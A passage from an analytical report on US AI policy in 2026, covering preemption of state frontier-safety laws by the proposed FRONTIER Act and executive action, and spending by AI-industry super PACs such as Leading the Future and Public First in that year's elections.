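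Nvidia had access to senior officials. Huang met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the week before the decision, and Nvidia staff took part in the White House meetings, according to Mitchell and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Evidence that officials removed open models from an earlier draft of the framework after those meetings would make a strong case for Nvidia's influence. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested the framework under freedom-of-information law, but the final text alone wouldn't show what had changed.

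The campaign may have mattered more to the idea of a ban. Officials might have held back even without any letters, since they had discussed similar restrictions in 2025 without adopting them, and Trump was preparing for a September summit with Xi Jinping. But industry's opposition seems to have affected their choices. In November officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. They wanted to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

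The letters had shown officials how widespread that anger would be, so the campaign deserves some credit for making a ban politically harder for a government already reluctant to impose one. A disclosure rule would still affect some of the signatories. DoorDash, for example, uses Kimi for some internal tasks and would have to say so on its website. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support inside the administration.

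## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

Congress could override all the state laws on frontier models, because the US Constitution makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and how much of a state's law survives depends on how Congress words the preemption clause. Companies that lose in the California or New York legislature can therefore try again in Congress.

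### Ceilings, floors and conflicts

Congress can include an express preemption clause in a statute to specify which state laws it overrides. The clause can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which overrides only weaker ones. If the statute has no such clause, a court can still set aside a state law under conflict preemption if nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

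Suppose a state requires large AI developers to have an outside audit every year, and Congress requires one every two years. Over four years, a developer would need two audits if the federal law were a ceiling that states could not exceed, and at least four if it were a floor. Two of the four state audits could also satisfy federal law if the auditor met both sets of standards. Otherwise, the developer might have to pay for six audits.

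If Congress wrote no preemption clause, the developer couldn't claim that obeying both laws was impossible, because an annual audit would satisfy both. It could instead argue that Congress required audits only every two years to limit the burden, and that the state's annual requirement defeats that purpose. The outcome would depend on what a court thought Congress had intended.

This example is easy because a yearly audit is plainly stricter. The comparison is harder if the state's yearly audit covers only paperwork while the federal one includes tests of the models. A court that compares the laws requirement by requirement may require the developer to undergo both audits, while a court that compares the two schemes as a whole may find that federal law overrides the state's. A floor clause therefore has to specify how to make the comparison and who makes it.

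### Attempts to override state laws since 2025

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, with the industry's support. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the clause's main backer in the Senate. She then abandoned the deal because she feared it would threaten state laws that protect children and musicians, and she proposed deleting the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July 2025. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for deletion after the deal collapsed. Supporters later tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

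President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off part of a federal broadband fund to states whose AI rules officials judged "onerous". An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argued within days. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows his objections through the year.

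The White House also lobbied state legislators directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, had written a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026, the administration told the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

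On 20 March the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC attacked it that day for offering little protection. Matt Schruers, president of the trade association CCIA, said it showed how urgent American leadership in AI is.

Colorado was the administration's main target. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, but on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped important testing requirements. The lawsuits probably helped bring about the change, but they don't fully explain it, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it and the state had already postponed it in 2025.

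Seven weeks after Colorado replaced its act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The statement described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This is a claim of conflict preemption, so a court would ask which federal requirement the state law conflicted with. That question will be hard to answer while Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

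The administration has gained more from pressuring states than from legal argument. A state that expects a lawsuit or the loss of federal money may back down even if it would have won in court.

### The House bill from June to November

The bill that became the FRONTIER Act has gone through three versions, and the state-law clause has changed each time.

| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
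|---|---|---|---|
| State laws that give way | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Duties on developers in three areas | Those less protective than the federal rules |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | No bill text yet |
| Outside audits | Every six months for frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Yearly for large developers, with continual assessment of the very largest | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |

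The June draft covered much more than catastrophic risk. It would have overridden the California law requiring summaries of training data, which industry had already narrowed in Sacramento, and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content. States would have kept their power to regulate how AI is used after release. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council among the draft's supporters, and Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO among its critics. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, rejected the draft as a basis for discussion.

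The strongest criticism came from people who liked the rest of the draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but "net-negative as written" because it overrode too much state law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called restricting state lawmakers "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

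When Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July, they had narrowed the clause considerably. Under Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), no state could adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how they assess and manage catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification of that work;
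- reports to government of safety incidents.

States could no longer write their own frontier-safety rules, but they could still pass general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke some of the federal rules.

The sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, so states would lose fewer powers, but the loss would last until Congress changed the law. Fiefia told a Washington panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That criticism applies to the June draft, and even more to a clause with no expiry date.

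The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described the clause as aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, but a judge might read the word "new" as limiting it to duties that states impose later. The clause on incident reports is broader than the sponsors' summary suggests. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions only frontier models, which limits the clauses on disclosure and audits, but the reporting clause covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". A state might therefore be unable to require the developer of a small medical model to report dangerous failures, even though the federal reporting duty would not cover that developer.

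Large developers would have at least a year after the bill became law to publish a safety framework, but the clause overriding state laws has no similar delay. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own rule even though the federal one had not yet taken effect. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which favours outside audits, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

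AVERI still praised the bill. In *What They're Saying*, Lori Trahan's office quoted nine organisations, including AVERI, Encode, the Foundation for American Innovation and LawAI, but not CCIA. Bullock, who works at LawAI, now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Several of the nine wanted further changes, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

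Public Knowledge changed sides in August. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, a release from Trahan's office, says the narrower clause met the group's central concern. This is fairly good evidence of influence, because the group objected before the text changed in the way it wanted. But Bullock, the AFL-CIO and many state lawmakers had also attacked the June clause, so Public Knowledge can claim only part of the credit.

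The draft's whistleblower protections disappeared in July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, calls the omission "odd" in a bill that lets members of the public report incidents. Obernolte already had a separate whistleblower bill before another committee, which may explain the omission. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since Section 9(b) covers reports by developers, not by their employees.

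On 1 September, Trahan urged the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill, but it did not advance. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers for the next Congress, she published the outline that turns the clause into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu is drafting a rival bill that would set a floor on testing, audits and disclosure. He accepts that federal rules may displace state ones once Congress has set a reasonable standard, but he would reject a ceiling.

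### The patchwork argument

Supporters of a single national rule point out that developers offer the same model in every state and can't easily build a different one for each. If states write different rules, a company has to track and reconcile them all. This is hardest for small companies, some of which may withdraw from the strictest states. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, adds that the burden could make the United States fall behind China. Supporters therefore want Congress to set one standard and stop states from adding to it.

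CCIA argues that states are writing too many rules, citing 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025. Only 131 of them, less than 12 per cent, became law, and the count doesn't show how many bills put conflicting duties on the same company. The frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are closely related. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

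The premise about small companies is also weak for these laws, because the heaviest duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue. It is stronger for rules that apply to every website. At the December panel, which Keith reported, Schruers cited state laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. That conflict is real, but the FRONTIER Act would not resolve it, because it lets states keep their own rules on protecting minors.

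In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Broadband Breakfast notes that both assumptions are CCIA's own.

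Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of national output, so $561 billion in added revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in additional output, or a little under 1 per cent of national output over ten years. For the estimate to be right, state AI laws, including those not yet passed, would have to be holding back the economy by that much. If the laws slowed AI adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, the tax gain would fall to roughly $280 billion. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to support a bill that overrides only frontier-safety rules. It also leaves out most of the harm that state laws might prevent, because it includes only the government's savings.

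### The argument from state experiments

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, so he thinks states should try different ones and let Congress learn from the results. States can also act while Congress is deadlocked and respond sooner to a new danger. They would lose both advantages if Congress barred them from acting.

Congress has learned from the states by copying their rules, but it did so before there was much evidence of how those rules worked. The FRONTIER Act uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and much of its text follows the state frontier laws. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and the three laws are so alike that comparing them would teach little.

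The more serious difficulty is that these experiments affect people in other states. If California made a developer change a model before release, people in Utah would get the changed model too, without having voted for anyone who wrote the rule. Fiefia partly accepts this, since he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill divides authority similarly, and would override the core of his proposal in Utah.

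Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Companies would get a fairly uniform standard, because states would have less reason to add to a strong federal law, but they wouldn't get the guarantee of uniformity they want. Schruers said preemption "for its own sake" wasn't the goal and the question was whether the country had a harmonised approach.

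### What the opponents of override would trade

Opponents of the moratorium and the June draft had little in common except the state laws they wanted to protect. Safety groups had won SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Privacy groups, child-safety campaigners and unions depend on state legislatures because Congress has passed so little on their issues. Republican state lawmakers were defending their own authority, and sometimes their own bills. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter warning that companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge state laws in court.

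A narrower bill can divide this coalition because its members would give up different things. Safety groups have the most to gain from a federal law and seem the most willing to give up state laws for one. The July bill would override much of SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored, yet Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "very much a step in the right direction". It would require the audits that opponents had removed from SB 53 and allow federal emergency orders against dangerous models.

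Public Knowledge was willing to give up state rules on catastrophic risk once the sponsors had protected privacy and consumer law. Child-safety groups would give up almost nothing under the July bill, because it lets states regulate age checks, parental controls and content that promotes self-harm. They had more reason to worry about the June draft, which had no child protections. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reported that Obernolte planned to leave those to separate legislation.

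EPIC would accept federal preemption only of state rules that directly conflict with a strong federal law. It has reason to be cautious about the July bill's exceptions, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who "owns" a model, even for internal use, unless they are solely a deployer. A bank that trained its own lending model could count as a developer and might try to use that status to avoid state duties. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said in June that the federation opposed any preemption of state power to regulate how companies develop and use AI.

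A floor would suit nearly all of these groups, but it gives the industry much less. CCIA's members would take on federal audits and still face stricter state laws. They might agree to that if Congress also offered, for example, a single incident report that every state had to accept. Obernolte has not agreed to the floor, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will also need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump's signature.

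Neither Butler nor Fiefia expects a comprehensive federal law within a year. Delay helps opponents of override because state laws stay in force and legislators can pass more of them. It is worse for the safety groups, which want federal law to require audits because the frontier laws in California and New York do not yet do so.

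## Election spending by AI groups

AI companies, executives and investors spent heavily on the elections for the Congress that meets in January 2027, funding both opponents and supporters of stricter rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

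### How campaign money could change a law

Election spending can affect legislation by changing who sits in the legislature. To show that it did, a researcher needs evidence that the spending changed the result and that the loser would have voted differently from the winner. Even then, one seat rarely decides a bill. White said in WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* that one junior member was unlikely to have much effect on federal AI law in the next couple of years.

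She thought the committees cared more about frightening other politicians. Evidence for this would be a case where a member had planned to support a bill but held back, and a draft, message or staff interview linked that decision to fear of the committees.

Spending may also buy access. Michael Beckel of Issue One told WKAR that spending helps shape "who is at the table" when members write a law. Calendars could show whether a group that couldn't get meetings before it spent money got them afterward, though meetings alone wouldn't show influence.

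All three claims face the same difficulty as claims about grants, because committees also tend to support people who already agree with them. Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, backed the Republican Andy Barr for a Senate seat in Kentucky. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Barr had said in March that he supported overriding state AI laws. If he votes that way in office, his vote won't be evidence that the money changed his mind.

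### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024 and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. Their biggest success was defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which they spent $40 million on, but Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026.

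The network says in its press release that it wants a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025). In practice this means a federal law that overrides state ones. The network's largest donors are Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, who together gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million. Reuters took the $50 million figure from Federal Election Commission records.

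These gifts add up to $75 million, but *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites FEC filings for a total of $125 million. *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* (Fox News) reports that the network was already claiming more than $125 million for 2025 alone. In June 2026, WKAR still gave the total as more than $75 million. The higher figure may include pledges or money that affiliates received, so the total of the named gifts is safer to use.

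Leading the Future passes most of its money to other committees. Koltai found that it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. Think Big advertised that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. Fairshake had also avoided mentioning its own industry. The tactic may win seats, but a victory is not evidence of what voters think of AI law.

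Some of the network's money is hard to trace. Leading the Future funds an advocacy nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message in which the nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, wrote that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever funded it or any affiliate, and OpenAI denied giving to Build American AI. The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

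### Public First and the other committees

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its advocacy nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Koltai found that the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC for Democrats; $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, a super PAC for Republicans; and $1 million to a bipartisan super PAC.

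*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its gift on elections. The gift could still increase the nonprofit's election spending, because if Anthropic pays for public education about AI policy, more of the other donors' money is free for campaigns. Those donors had given about $40 million, more than enough to cover the $24.3 million the nonprofit passed to super PACs.

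Most of those donors are anonymous. Carson has said they include employees of OpenAI and Google, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Both networks have money from undisclosed donors, but Public First relies on it more for its election spending, because Leading the Future's largest donors gave to a super PAC, which must name them.

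Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that launched in June 2026, opposes candidates whom the AI industry supports. Meta concentrated on the states, where legislators had passed the frontier-safety laws. It planned to put $20 million into a California committee and $45 million into its American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) says that the project aims partly to counter state regulation of AI. Meta's planned $65 million doesn't belong in totals for congressional races.

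| What the figure covers | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Both main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Federal filings, analysed by Sledge |
| All AI super PACs, House and Senate races | $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, from federal filings |
| Leading the Future, whole election | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit, which doesn't give its basis |
| Public First, whole election | More than $63 million | Public First's own figure |

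The last two rows add up to $117 million, far more than the tracker's total for all AI super PACs combined. Citation Needed's *Elections*, a page of the tracker, counts only independent expenditures. These are payments for advertisements, mail and similar campaigning for or against a candidate, made without the candidate's involvement. The figures in the last two rows may also include state races, transfers to other committees, advertisements about issues and overheads.

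### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan in October 2025. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary was likely to decide who won the seat. Leading the Future made him its first target, and Think Big spent more than $8 million against him. Some of its messages attacked his past work at Palantir, a software company that has contracts with the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency.

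Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies that Public First spent about $13 million, so the higher figure may include spending that Sledge didn't count. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Public First and other groups, including one started by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, spent a total of $19 million supporting Bores.

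Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, by 35 per cent to 39 on 23 June 2026. If the attacks moved a little over 2 per cent of voters from Bores to Lasher, they decided the race. But Lasher had other advantages. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) says Lasher campaigned as the most experienced candidate and had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million to help him. Israel was a major issue, though the leading candidates mostly agreed on it. According to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*, Lasher represented the West Side in the state legislature and Bores the East Side, so each had a local base.

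The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin is not a neutral source, but Weigel had written months earlier, in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025), that Bores was far from the lead when the group attacked him and that the attention boosted his campaign. His later rise also followed millions of dollars of spending in his favour. Nobody can tell from the result alone how much the attacks, the publicity and the supporting advertisements each contributed.

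Congress changed less than the amount spent might suggest. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he said he wouldn't take his "cues" from either AI company. Congress lost a member who knew the subject unusually well, but it probably didn't lose a vote for regulation. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal, with Leading the Future warning politicians against regulating AI without the industry's input and Public First promising to support those who led the push for regulation.

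The campaign caused trouble for Leading the Future's donors. OpenAI employees complained about the network to their managers in May, and on 1 June the company published a statement distancing itself from the group. After Bores lost, the objections grew, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes his internal message saying the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't donate again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

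### What the November results measure

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates in the election of 3 November, and 41 of them (85 per cent) won seats in Congress, according to NDTV Profit. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59 per cent) won. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, so its total could have risen to 43 (90 per cent).

The rates depend mostly on which races each group entered, so they are not a reliable measure of effectiveness. In the invented example below, Committee A chooses mainly safe seats, which one party almost always wins, and Committee B prefers contested ones.

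| | Safe seats backed | Contested seats backed | Wins without the money | Wins with the money | Seats changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A | 40 | 8 | 38 safe + 3 contested = 41 | 38 safe + 3 contested = 41 | 0 |
| Committee B | 5 | 12 | 5 safe + 3 contested = 8 | 5 safe + 5 contested = 10 | 2 |

A committee could win 85 per cent of its races without changing any results, while another could win 59 per cent and change two. This hypothetical example doesn't show that Public First did better, since the committee with the higher win rate could instead have changed more results. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to estimate how each candidate would have done without it, perhaps by comparing similar races that the committees did and did not enter.

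Leading the Future chose many safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He thinks the networks avoided those races because the public is hostile to AI. Leading the Future instead explained that it considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

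That reasoning makes sense, because whoever wins the primary in a safe seat will usually win the general election. The best place to look for an effect is therefore a close primary. In North Carolina, for example, Representative Valerie Foushee had more than $1.6 million in help from a Public First committee when she narrowly defeated a more progressive challenger. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so her seat matters more to AI law than most. Spending didn't always succeed in primaries. In Illinois, the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often", according to Fortune (2026).

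A large national swing toward Democrats also affected the results. They won both chambers and picked up Senate seats in five states that Donald Trump had carried by double digits, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*. Stan cites Fortune's finding that, in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline", so AI may have contributed to her defeat, but Republicans also lost in many other places.

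Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint. Both lost, but Flint might have lost anyway, given the political conditions that year.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with help from Public First. The group gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. It is unclear whether he needed the money, but he will have more influence over federal AI law in Congress than he had as a state senator.

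### Whether the money deterred legislators

In February 2026 Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were "scared" that the AI industry would repeat Fairshake's success. His group wants stricter rules, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his opponents' power, except perhaps to attract donors. In the NBC exit poll that November, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it helped. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would be "much more frightened" of opposing voters than of the industry's spending.

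People who dislike AI do not necessarily vote on it. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports an election-day exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. Public concern had grown during the year, but the exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people oppose partly because of electricity bills. A legislator could satisfy many of these voters by opposing a local data centre and still vote against audits of frontier models.

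Some politicians resisted the industry and did well. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah AI bill the White House had helped to kill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won his June primary. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. McAdams, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Leading the Future also says it wants guardrails, so his statement does little to show independence. The dispute is about how strict the guardrails should be and whether states can add to them.

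Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, is a stronger example of a politician whom election spending may have influenced. She had called an attempt to override state AI laws "outrageous". Think Big then spent about $292,000 on advertisements supporting her. When a reporter asked about the endorsement, she stressed the need to regulate AI, and her spokesman said that she hadn't sought it. Shortly after the reporter contacted Leading the Future, Hoyle issued a new statement saying she refused "to ignore industry", according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. She had also filled out a questionnaire from Build American AI. The episode suggests that the network had some access to her and that she didn't want to offend it, but it doesn't show that she changed her position on state laws. A later vote to override them would be much stronger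 evidence of a change.

Even a network that loses many races can affect legislation, because it is easier to block a bill than to pass one. If 62 senators support compulsory audits, the bill's opponents need to win over only three of them to leave it short of 60. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He added that anyone serious about passing it should build a broad coalition, which sounds like a request to join the negotiations.

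Leading the Future needs Congress to pass a bill, because deadlock preserves the state laws its donors want to override. Public First, which opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards, can also use the Senate's rules to block a bill that does so. Leading the Future's money is probably more useful for weakening a federal bill than for getting the one it wants. The group ended the election with just over $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028.
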